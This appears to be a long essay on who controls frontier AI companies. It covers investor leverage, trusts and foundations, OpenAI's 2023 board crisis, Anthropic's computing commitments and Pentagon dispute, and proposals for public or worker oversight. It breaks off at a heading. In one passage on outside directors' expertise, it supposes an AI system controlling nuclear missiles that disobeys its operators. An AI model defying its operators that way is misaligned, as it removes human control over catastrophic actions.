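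The harm to Unilever's investors is uncertain too. Fried and Reiter mention that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that week. Gioino gives a larger figure, $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. During those months Unilever also tried and failed to buy a consumer health business, which upset many shareholders and makes the larger figure even harder to attribute to the announcement. Fried also has a personal connection to the subject, having testified as an expert in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, though this doesn't make the paper's evidence wrong.

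The other half of the double trouble, the defeat of the guardians' own mission, is easier to see. But the directors at Ben & Jerry's failed partly because they had too little power. They could refuse to renew a licence, but they could not stop Unilever from giving the licensee something better. A board with full control of the brand might still have cost Unilever a lot of money, but it would probably have ended the sale of the ice cream in Israel. This case seems to count more against dividing one decision between two bodies than against guardians in general.

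### Are foundation-owned companies counterexamples?

Self-appointed guardians have controlled Novo Nordisk and Hershey for generations without a comparable disaster. This seems to contradict Fried and Reiter, but they reply that these guardians want roughly what investors want. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep funding the school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs dividends for its grants, and it can meet its other main aim, providing a stable basis for the company's work, just by keeping control. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, must sometimes put humanity's benefit ahead of profit. Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors to harm, so they are not counterexamples either.

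This distinction is mostly convincing, but it weakens the evidence on both sides. If Novo Nordisk does not count against the thesis because its foundation profits from drug sales, advocates of AI trusts cannot cite the survival of Danish companies as support either. The distinction is also easier to draw in hindsight. Ben & Jerry's social mission probably helped to sell ice cream for 20 years, so someone who studied the company in 2019 might well have grouped it with Novo Nordisk.

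Reuters is harder to reconcile with Fried and Reiter's argument, because its trustees could outvote investors for the sake of a principle without owning the company. Fried and Reiter could answer that customers pay a news agency to be unbiased, so the principle is good for business. The Reuters trustees also did less than the directors at Ben & Jerry's, since they could act only when someone threatened to take control of the company or undermine its principles. That suggests guardians with a narrow task may be safer for investors, even if investors cannot dismiss them.

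### What the lasting cases share

The table compares the older arrangements with Ben & Jerry's. It leaves out Patagonia and the U.S. Steel golden share, which are too recent to count as lasting.

| Arrangement | Since | Does the controller or guardian gain from profits? | Does the company depend on new share sales? | What can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 1924 (foundation) | Yes, through 28% of the stock | No | Who sits on most of the board |
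| Hershey | 1918 | Yes, for the school | No | Who sits on the board |
| Bosch | 1964 | Hardly at all | No | Almost everything shareholders vote on |
| Reuters | 1984 | No | No | Takeovers and changes to its principles |
| Federal Reserve Banks | 1913 | The Treasury gets the surplus | No, members must buy stock | National monetary policy |
| Ben & Jerry's | 2000 | No | No, Unilever paid for it | Mission and brand, in conflict with the owner's powers |

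None of the lasting companies regularly needs to raise money by selling new shares. They pay for most of their growth from profits or loans, so investors who dislike the controller can sell their shares but cannot cut off the company's funding. This is probably the most important condition for an arrangement to last, and AI developers do not yet meet it. It is not enough by itself, because Ben & Jerry's also met it and its arrangement did not last.

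The lasting cases also have a clearer division of power. At Bosch and Novo Nordisk, one body can settle almost any dispute by voting, while at Reuters the trustees step in only when a particular threat arises. At Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, the directors and the owner could each claim authority over the same licence. An AI company that gives trustees control of safety and executives control of products will face this problem whenever a product is unsafe, unless its charter names the body that makes the final decision.

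Most of the lasting controllers also answer to someone outside the company. A Danish agency supervises Novo Nordisk's foundation, Pennsylvania's attorney general supervises Hershey's trust, and Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's terms. Supervisors in two states oversee OpenAI's Foundation, and its stake in OpenAI is about the same size as the Novo Nordisk foundation's stake in Novo Nordisk. Anthropic's trust has neither an outside supervisor of this kind nor a stake, so it is more like the industrial trust at Bosch, except that it must share power with founders and keep the confidence of public investors.

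## What power do investors keep without votes?

Novo Nordisk pays for its own growth, so shareholders who dislike its controlling foundation can do little except sell. OpenAI and Anthropic still need outsiders' money, computing power and skilled labour, so whoever supplies these can bargain over what the companies do. Taking away an investor's votes need not reduce this informal control.

### Five sources of pressure

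Venture capital firms usually pay in stages, so their bargaining position improves as the company runs out of cash. Weiss explains that the company can't easily find other investors, because a refusal by those who know it well makes others suspicious. Investors could therefore demand an early release in exchange for the next payment, even if trustees had chosen every director. Anthropic already has some conditional funding from Google, which has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

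AI developers also need computing power to train new models and to run the ones they sell. In 2023 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. A supplier can also apply pressure without cutting off service, by serving other customers first when chips are scarce or asking for a higher price when a contract ends. A company whose board had just delayed one model might then struggle to train the next.

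Employees who own shares have a reason to care about profit, and they can leave. An engineer paid only a salary mainly needs the company to survive, so she may prefer caution. An engineer with most of her wealth in the company's shares gains a lot if a risky release doubles their price. Directors who block that release may lose people they cannot replace.

Lenders can use loan terms to make delay expensive. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* summarises a Fortune report on one such deal, which Anthropic made with the chipmaker Broadcom in March 2026. Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market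 price.

On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic another $1.68 billion a year. If Broadcom converted all the notes at the discount, it would receive shares worth about $49.4 billion, a gain of $7.4 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Broadcom has no vote on whether to delay a model, but directors considering a long delay have to take these costs into account.

Some of Anthropic's largest customers and sales partners also own part of it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services. These sales supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and nearly half of it by early 2026, according to Hindustan Times. All three also build or sell competing models and could steer buyers towards those. Customers can also leave fairly easily. Many large clients have no long-term contract, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue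 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). If directors withheld a feature that the biggest buyers wanted, revenue could fall within weeks.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members, and no investor could remove any of them. On Friday, November 17, four of the six dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

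Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. When the talks failed, Microsoft announced that it would hire him to lead a new AI team and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them too. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

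The employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, who now began to pull out. Some investors considered valuing their holdings in OpenAI at zero. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The share sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times OpenAI's value a year earlier.

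Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, notes that a later independent review attributed the dispute to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the directors acted within their discretion, but they moved quickly, did not give Altman a chance to respond and did not expect to destabilise the company.

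Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, but it also produced sworn evidence about Altman's dismissal. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. If the other directors shared that belief, they badly underestimated how much they depended on the staff.

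### Did investors win?

A job offer from Microsoft would have achieved little if most employees had wanted to stay, and investors who threatened to value their shares at zero would mainly have hurt themselves. Many people still concluded that investors had overruled the board. Microsoft got the chief executive it wanted and, soon afterwards, a nonvoting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in 2024 amid antitrust concerns.

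The employees seem to have won with Microsoft's help. A mass resignation would have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff, and Microsoft's offer made resigning much less risky. The employees' motives are harder to establish. They stood to lose money from the failed share sale, but many also liked Altman and had seen no evidence against him.

The board's silence probably made the revolt larger, because employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, more people might have stayed, though a good explanation would not have saved the share sale. The case therefore shows that employees can defeat directors who remove a popular chief executive without explaining why. Employees might react differently if the directors delayed a dangerous model and the chief executive agreed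 with them.

### Why well-meaning directors give in

Weiss argues that even directors who care only about the public will sometimes yield to an investor who cares only about profit. In his example, a startup that is nearly out of cash is about to release its first product. A safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 but make it less profitable. The investor threatens to let the startup close unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

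| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Directors' choice without the threat | Directors' choice under the threat | What the threat costs society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Let the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

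In the bottom row, the directors give in because a somewhat unsafe product worth 5 is better for society than no product. Weiss concludes that only "fundamentalists", who would reduce risk at any cost, could resist every threat of this kind. Such people would also keep many useful products off the market.

His example assumes that the investor will certainly carry out the threat. Suppose instead that the directors think there is a probability *q* that he will, and that the product is worth *V* without the feature, where *V* is positive. If they refuse, they expect a value of (1 − *q*) × (*V* + 10). If they give in, they get *V*. They should therefore refuse whenever

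*q* < 10 / (*V* + 10)

When *V* is 5, directors should give in only if the investor is at least 67% likely to carry out the threat. When *V* is 90, a 10% chance is enough. So directors who believe their product will do enormous good are the easiest to pressure, which is worrying because AI founders often expect the technology to cure diseases and end poverty.

An investor's threat is also more credible when the investor would lose less by carrying it out. A venture capital firm that lets a healthy company close destroys its own stake, so its threat to do so may be a bluff. Microsoft could have hired OpenAI's staff and continued much of the work, so directors had more reason to take its threat seriously.

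### What outside directors may not know

Weiss also questions the trustees' expertise. Directors can harm the public because they profit from a bad decision or because they honestly misjudge a risk. Trustees without shares are less likely to harm the public for profit, but they may be more likely to misjudge a risk than the founders, who have worked on the technology for years.

How much this matters depends on the product. If an AI system that controls nuclear missiles disobeyed its operators, the result would clearly be catastrophic, but only an expert can estimate how likely that is. A program that recommends music is easy to understand, but judging whether it will narrow a country's culture takes a different kind of knowledge, so a former diplomat might be a good director for the music company but a poor one for the missile company.

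Founders can advise the trustees, but the trustees may not believe them when they say a model is safe. The trustees may suspect them of wanting the money and block a harmless product. They have little reason to doubt a warning that a model is dangerous, because the founders would be speaking against their own financial interest. Weiss's argument seems strongest when the founders understand a danger and want to avoid it, since their expertise does not help the public if they want to take the risk anyway.

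Appointing experts reduces the problem. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. He can question the technical staff in ways most outside directors can't, but he still has to rely on the company for information.

### How shareholding staff can pull a company off course

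In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift", in which companies gradually give up their social aims. Suppose a buyer offers shareholders a high price for a clean factory that he plans to run more cheaply by polluting. Each shareholder may dislike the plan, but her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she sells. Managers who expect such an offer may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

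The Harvard Law Review's 2025 chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic applied the usual remedy, taking power away from shareholders, but overlooked a greater danger. Both companies gave large shareholdings to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

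One remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it would have great influence over pay. Such awards also usually run for three years, while some dangers from AI may take much longer to appear, so a researcher could collect all her shares before anyone finds a problem with the system she helped build.

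The chapter also considers paying staff in cash and raising money through unusual loans. Some bonds would need no repayment if the company met its social goals. Another kind of loan would charge low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Few investors would lend on such terms, and those who did would not lend enough to pay for the computing power of a leading AI developer.

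The chapter's account fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023, but its explanation of the cause is openly speculative. The chapter also appeared before OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, and that reversal is the best evidence that this kind of drift has limits.

### Why formal rights still matter

Even in November 2023, Altman had to bargain with the directors he defeated. He accepted an investigation into his conduct and returned without his board seat, which he did not regain until March 2024. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on as a director. If the directors had been only advisers, Altman and his supporters could have ignored them.

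The events of 2025 are better evidence because much more money was involved. Investors got the uncapped shares they wanted, but OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had something definite to protect because the nonprofit held legal control rather than just a promise that OpenAI would listen to it.

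Weiss accepts that formal control matters but objects to treating it as the only kind of control. The retreat also depended on public officials with power over charities, and no officials have equivalent power over Anthropic's trust. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who spoke to Stokel-Walker, thinks the final agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals did. But she worries about the overlap between the two boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

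A right to stop a release is also of little use if nobody consults the people who hold it. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, unless the Foundation's safety committee steps in. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic to leave such decisions to its board. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who fail to act, but by then the model may already be on sale.

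### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

In September 2026 Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over a decade, according to the draft prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. About 80% of this spending either could not be cancelled or was owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Its commitments had reached $895.4 billion by November 2, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, and they were $900.9 billion in a filing eight days later. The later totals include payments as late as 2045, so they are not directly comparable with the September figure.

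Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of these commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. Unless revenue grows, these payments alone will exceed it. Amodei said early in the year that if revenue grew fivefold annually instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

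These computing contracts make it more expensive to delay a release as a precaution. If 80% of next year's payments are fixed, Anthropic owes about $14 billion a quarter even if it releases nothing new. If a three-month delay reduced revenue by a tenth, or $1.7 billion, the company would save almost nothing on its computing bill to offset the loss, though it could use the idle chips for safety tests.

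Anthropic could afford to hold back one model for a few months. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Shortly before the listing, Observer reported that Anthropic expected about $84.6 billion more, after fees, from the public and private share sales. Together these sums would cover less than a third of its commitments, so the board could not slow the company down for several years without new terms from its suppliers.

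The suppliers depend on Anthropic too. In October Broadcom announced a $63 billion deal in which a new company will borrow money, buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. Google expects at least $114.5 billion from Anthropic by 2033, and Amazon expects $110 billion by 2036. None of them would gain by driving Anthropic into bankruptcy, so a threat to cut it off would be hard to believe. They are more likely to press Anthropic to keep its sales growing.

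Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic's strategic partners hold shares with minimal voting rights, but votes were never the main source of Amazon's or Google's influence. Google can still refuse to supply more computing capacity, set the price of the next contract and decide how prominently to offer Claude to its customers. An ordinary fund that gives up its vote may be left with only the right to sell its shares.

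Anthropic said the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources, which seems right. But Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the buyers in the $26 billion private sale, so the same fundraising also gave suppliers a larger stake in Anthropic's profits. No supplier is publicly known so far to have used its position to speed up the release of a Claude model.

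### Pressure from the Pentagon

A government can also pressure a company without owning any of it. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might endanger national security. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* reports that Anthropic had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. Amodei had objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

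The designation threatened Anthropic's own sales to the government and could also force defence contractors to stop using its products in their military work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have contracts with the Pentagon, so the government could put pressure on Anthropic through the companies that sell it computing power, resell Claude and own its shares.

Anthropic sued the government in March, claiming retaliation. A federal judge in California ruled in Anthropic's favour, while a judge in Washington, DC, sided with the government in a separate, narrower case. Both sides were appealing when Anthropic published its prospectus in October, so the legal limits on the government's actions were still unsettled.

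In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt uses the dispute to compare OpenAI and Anthropic. He considers OpenAI's legal protections for its mission the most elaborate of any leading AI developer's, yet OpenAI did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic resisted despite having weaker protections. He concludes that the difference came from "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

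The timing supports him. In February 2026 the trust had not yet appointed a majority of Anthropic's board, and the founders' special voting share did not exist. But this is one dispute involving two companies, which may have faced different demands. Anthropic's investors also had little cause to rebel, since three months later the company announced a funding round at a $965 billion valuation. Amodei's refusal shows that a determined leader can resist the state, but we don't know whether he could have done so if the company had been running out of money.

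Goldblatt sees a similar limit in the public benefit corporation, a form meant for companies that start from profit. OpenAI began with a mission and added profit later, and he thinks the form's legal protection can shelter directors who move the company towards profit. Commercial pressure can then build for years without any single decision triggering a formal check.

### Which threats have the most evidence?

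The table lists six ways investors or others could regain control that a company had tried to place elsewhere. It ranks them by how much evidence there is for each, not by how much damage each could do.

| Rank | Route | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence on capital | Investors made funding conditional on removing OpenAI's profit cap | The nonprofit kept control |
| 2 | Amendment of the rules | OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic in 2026, and Ben & Jerry's after its change of owner | Amendments often result from some other pressure |
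| 3 | Loss of staff | The revolt at OpenAI in 2023 | A single case, about a leader and not a product |
| 4 | Competition | OpenAI's rivals offered investors ordinary shares | Hard to separate from the need for capital |
| 5 | State coercion | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Anthropic refused, and the courts disagreed |
| 6 | Selection of friendly guardians | New directors at OpenAI after Altman's return | No proof that they judged differently because of who chose them |

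Dependence on capital comes first because it has already changed a leading developer's structure and recurs with every round of funding. It can also influence decisions without an open threat. Directors who know they will need $50 billion next year may avoid a decision that would frighten investors, and nobody outside the boardroom would learn that they had considered it.

I rank amendment above loss of staff because it has happened several times, although a determined enough group of voters or officials can block it. Competition may deserve a higher rank. Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released two more models in November. These releases fit the view that no developer can slow down alone, but Anthropic might have released the same models without a rival if it thought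 they were safe.

The evidence on friendly guardians is thin partly because such failures are hard to see. Musk alleged in his lawsuit that Altman had picked OpenAI's new directors and that Microsoft had approved them, but Musk owns a competitor and had an interest in saying so. At Anthropic, the founders helped choose the first trustees. If guardians chosen this way always agree with the executives, there will be no dismissal, lawsuit or leaked letter to reveal it. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and some large stockholders can sue the trustees, but stockholders are unlikely to sue a trustee for letting a profitable product go ahead.

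## Who should hold the control that investors give up?

Guardians whom a company's founders helped to choose may never disagree with them, which is one reason to look for a body that answers to more people. The argument for a broader body runs as follows:

1. Some decisions about advanced AI put people at serious risk or set terms they must live under, whether or not they own shares or use the product.
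2. Anyone who makes such decisions for other people needs authority from them, or from someone who answers to them.
3. Buying shares gives an investor a claim on the company but no authority over people outside it.
4. So a body that answers to the people affected should have a say in those decisions.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl made a similar argument about large companies in 1985. He held that owning a business does not entitle anyone to govern the people who work there. With AI, the argument extends beyond employees to people who have no connection to the company.

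This argument counts against founders with extra votes and trustees who choose their own successors as much as against investors. But it doesn't show that the public needs board seats, because people can also influence companies through the law. Cars kill pedestrians, for example, and pedestrians have no representatives on Ford's board, but they vote for the legislators who set speed limits and braking standards.

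Deciding who is affected is also hard. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect could vote on it, nearly everyone would vote on nearly everything. Such a broad vote sounds less absurd for a company whose model could help someone start a pandemic than it does for most companies.

### Do investors pay for their mistakes?

Critics usually object that a broader body would be slow, poorly informed or easy for interest groups to capture, whereas investors at least lose money when they are wrong.

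Investors' losses are limited, however. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model that does $5 trillion of damage. Its shareholders don't have to pay the company's debts, so they can lose only their $1 trillion, and other people bear the remaining $4 trillion. If the company instead delays a harmless model and gives up $10 billion in profit, the shareholders bear the whole loss. They therefore have a stronger reason to prevent needless delays than to prevent catastrophes.

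The worries about speed, knowledge and capture are harder to answer, and they apply to some bodies more than others. The table compares seven candidates.

| Body | Who chooses it | Who can remove its members | What it knows | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selecting trustees or charity board | Founders at first, then the members | Usually only the other members | What the company tells it, plus its members' expertise | Whatever the charter allows, often only by replacing directors |
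| Employees | The company, by hiring them | The company, by dismissing them | More than any outsider | Almost anything if most refuse to work, but little by legal right |
| Users | Anyone can join by using the product | Nobody | How the product behaves in daily use | A product that enough of them abandon |
| Randomly chosen citizens | A lottery | Usually nobody, but terms are short | What organisers and witnesses tell them | Nothing, unless a charter or law gives them a veto |
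| Directors named by the state | Ministers or a president | The same officials | What other directors know | Nothing alone, unless they hold a majority |
| Regulator | An elected government | The government; courts can overturn its decisions | What the law lets it demand | Sales in its territory |
| International body | Member states | Member states | What states and companies disclose | Only what its members will enforce |

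Some people who have held power like the trustees' think it is not enough. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, later wrote that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit and that governments must play an active role. TIME, which quoted them in 2024, also spoke to Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute. He thought Anthropic had done a good job with its structure but called such arrangements "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern AGI, an objection that would apply even if the trustees made excellent decisions.

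Users are an awkward group to put in charge. One vote per account would invite fake accounts, while votes proportional to spending would favour the few big customers that supply much of Anthropic's revenue. Users also benefit from a product, unlike bystanders, who may bear only its risks.

An international body fits the scale of the problem best but has the least power. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but it relies on states to act on its reports, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A comparable agency for AI would depend heavily on the United States and China, where the leading developers are based.

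### Can a lottery choose the deciders?

A randomly chosen panel is hard to capture in advance because nobody knows who will serve. It can also reflect the public fairly well if it is large enough. If 60% of adults would oppose a release after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 25 would have a majority opposed about 85% of the time, and a panel of 151 more than 99% of the time.

Those figures depend on everyone invited agreeing to serve and on the organisers presenting the evidence fairly. An organiser who picks the witnesses can influence the result without bribing anyone.

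Ireland's Citizens' Assembly showed that such a panel can deal with a bitterly contested question. Its 99 randomly selected members spent five weekends over five months on abortion, and in 2017 they recommended a much more liberal law. Voters removed the constitutional ban the next year. But the Assembly could only advise, and five months is a long time to hold back an AI model when a competitor may match it within three months.

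In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. If such an assembly had 150 seats allocated by population, about six members would be American, and India and China would have about 26 each. That is fair by headcount, but the American government seems unlikely to let this assembly halt an American company's product. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, seeks a place for community assemblies in the existing talks. Governments could accept this more easily because they would keep the final decision.

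### Ferreras's two chambers

Employees know more about a model than any outside body, and they have some claim to a vote even apart from that knowledge. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras argues in *Firms as Political Entities* (2017) that a company governs its workers much as a state governs its citizens. She thinks the workers who supply labour and the investors who supply capital should both consent to how the company is run.

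One proposal models company governance on a two-house parliament. Investors would elect one chamber and workers the other. The chief executive would answer to both, and a major decision would need a majority in each. This would give workers more power than German law does. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

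Ferreras would share control between a chamber of investors and a chamber of workers, so investors would keep a veto. The effect of that veto in an AI company depends on what happens when the chambers disagree. If releasing a model requires a majority in both chambers, either one can stop a dangerous release, but if delaying a model requires both, either one can force the release. A charter based on her plan would have to settle which rule applies before the first dispute.

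Her plan would also protect outsiders only when workers and investors disagreed. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all the staff and the main investors wanted Altman back, so two chambers would probably have restored him faster. A third chamber for the public could represent outsiders, but then any of three groups could block a decision.

### The Collective Intelligence Project's proposals

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that designs ways for the public to help govern technology, would combine several of these bodies. Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein set out its menu for AI companies in Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*:

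- **Employee shares with extra votes.** When the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees shares with ten votes each.
- **A stakeholder council.** Experts and members of the public would take turns serving. The council might hold a board seat or have a contract with the company, like the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions.
- **Evaluation juries.** Specialists in a relevant field would score how serious a test result was, in cases where the line between acceptable and unacceptable is blurry.
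- **A purpose trust or golden share.** An outside body would protect the mission, perhaps with a right to stop specific violations.

The proposal describes its own weaknesses. Employees may not act in the public interest when a small elite among them could become very rich. A purpose trust that owns a whole company usually needs positive cash flow before it can raise money, which few AI developers have. If a company waits too long, powerful stakeholders may block the change.

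Schneider and colleagues leave open whether the council's decisions would bind the company, which matters more than who sits on the council. A council with one seat on a board of seven can inform the other directors, but it cannot stop a release that four of them want.

The Collective Intelligence Project also wants to spread ownership before anyone becomes enormously rich. In its *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that the Windfall Clause would take effect only after one company had gained enough power to ignore it. They suggest policies such as encouraging AI companies to list their shares, pooling computing power internationally and improving pay for the people who supply data and labour.

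However, they understate what the clause would raise. They write that a company earning 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of its profits, but under the illustrative rates it would owe 1.81% of *world output*, or about 18% of its profits. Their point about timing still holds. But wider share ownership would not give the public control either, if the new shares had as few votes as Anthropic's.

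### What happened when companies asked the public?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested ways to let the public influence how their models behave. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a written list of principles called a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to find out what ordinary Americans would put in one. As Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe it, the trial had four main steps:

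1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never come across generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275, and selected the ones with the broadest support.
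4. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

To measure broad support, the researchers sorted voters into two groups with different opinions and multiplied the groups' approval rates. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one like a statement. Then 80% of all voters approve, but the statement scores only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, well below the 0.723 needed in practice. A large majority therefore could not impose a rule that half of the minority did not support.

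The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about 50%. It put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles. They also did not specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles, although many of the hardest decisions involve such conflicts.

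OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic rule-making, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that many teams saw opinions change from day to day, and that some found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. One team still wrote guidelines, including on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported.

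OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

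### Was any of it binding?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public for input on their models' rules, but neither gave the public control over them. Anthropic used its public-input trial to train an experimental model, while Claude continued to rely on a constitution that Anthropic described as "curated by Anthropic employees". The company added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI's staff decided which of the public's suggestions to adopt, putting off some and rejecting others. They did not show participants the final proposals to check that staff had understood their views. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules, so the public had less influence over those than over the others.

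In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it treats as the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that a team in San Francisco chose values for a model used in dozens of countries, and that the document is so thorough that it seems to settle questions the public should still be debating. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves most of its design open.

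The trials show that about 1,000 strangers can agree on many rules for a chatbot and that a company can train a model on those rules with little loss in performance. They are much weaker evidence that the public can decide on deployment. Nobody asked the participants whether to release a model that might be dangerous, or showed them confidential test results. The companies also risked little, since they could ignore any answer they disliked.

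### Limits that apply to every owner

A government can give the public some control without changing anyone's shares, by limiting what any owner may release. In a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, a majority in each wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* reports support ranging from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

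The European Union has gone furthest towards creating one. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict sales in the EU or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

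The European Commission owns no shares in these companies, and founders cannot outvote it. It also answers indirectly to voters, because national governments nominate its members and the elected European Parliament can dismiss them all with a two-thirds vote. But developers do not need approval from the Commission to release a model, so the Commission might not act until people are already using it. A developer can also keep selling the model outside the EU.

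The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is much weaker. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might give directors better information, but the accord gave nobody new power to stop a release.

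Public law has its own weaknesses. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that regulators may know far less than the companies or come to share their outlook, and that developers may move abroad. They suggest combining regulation with changes to corporate governance. In the strongest version, a federal agency would charter every AI developer, set rules for its board and revoke the charter if the company behaved dangerously enough. A cautious company would then no longer lose investors to domestic rivals with looser rules. But they also fear that regulators could relax when they shouldn't because a company's governance structure looks impressive.

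### When the state holds the switch

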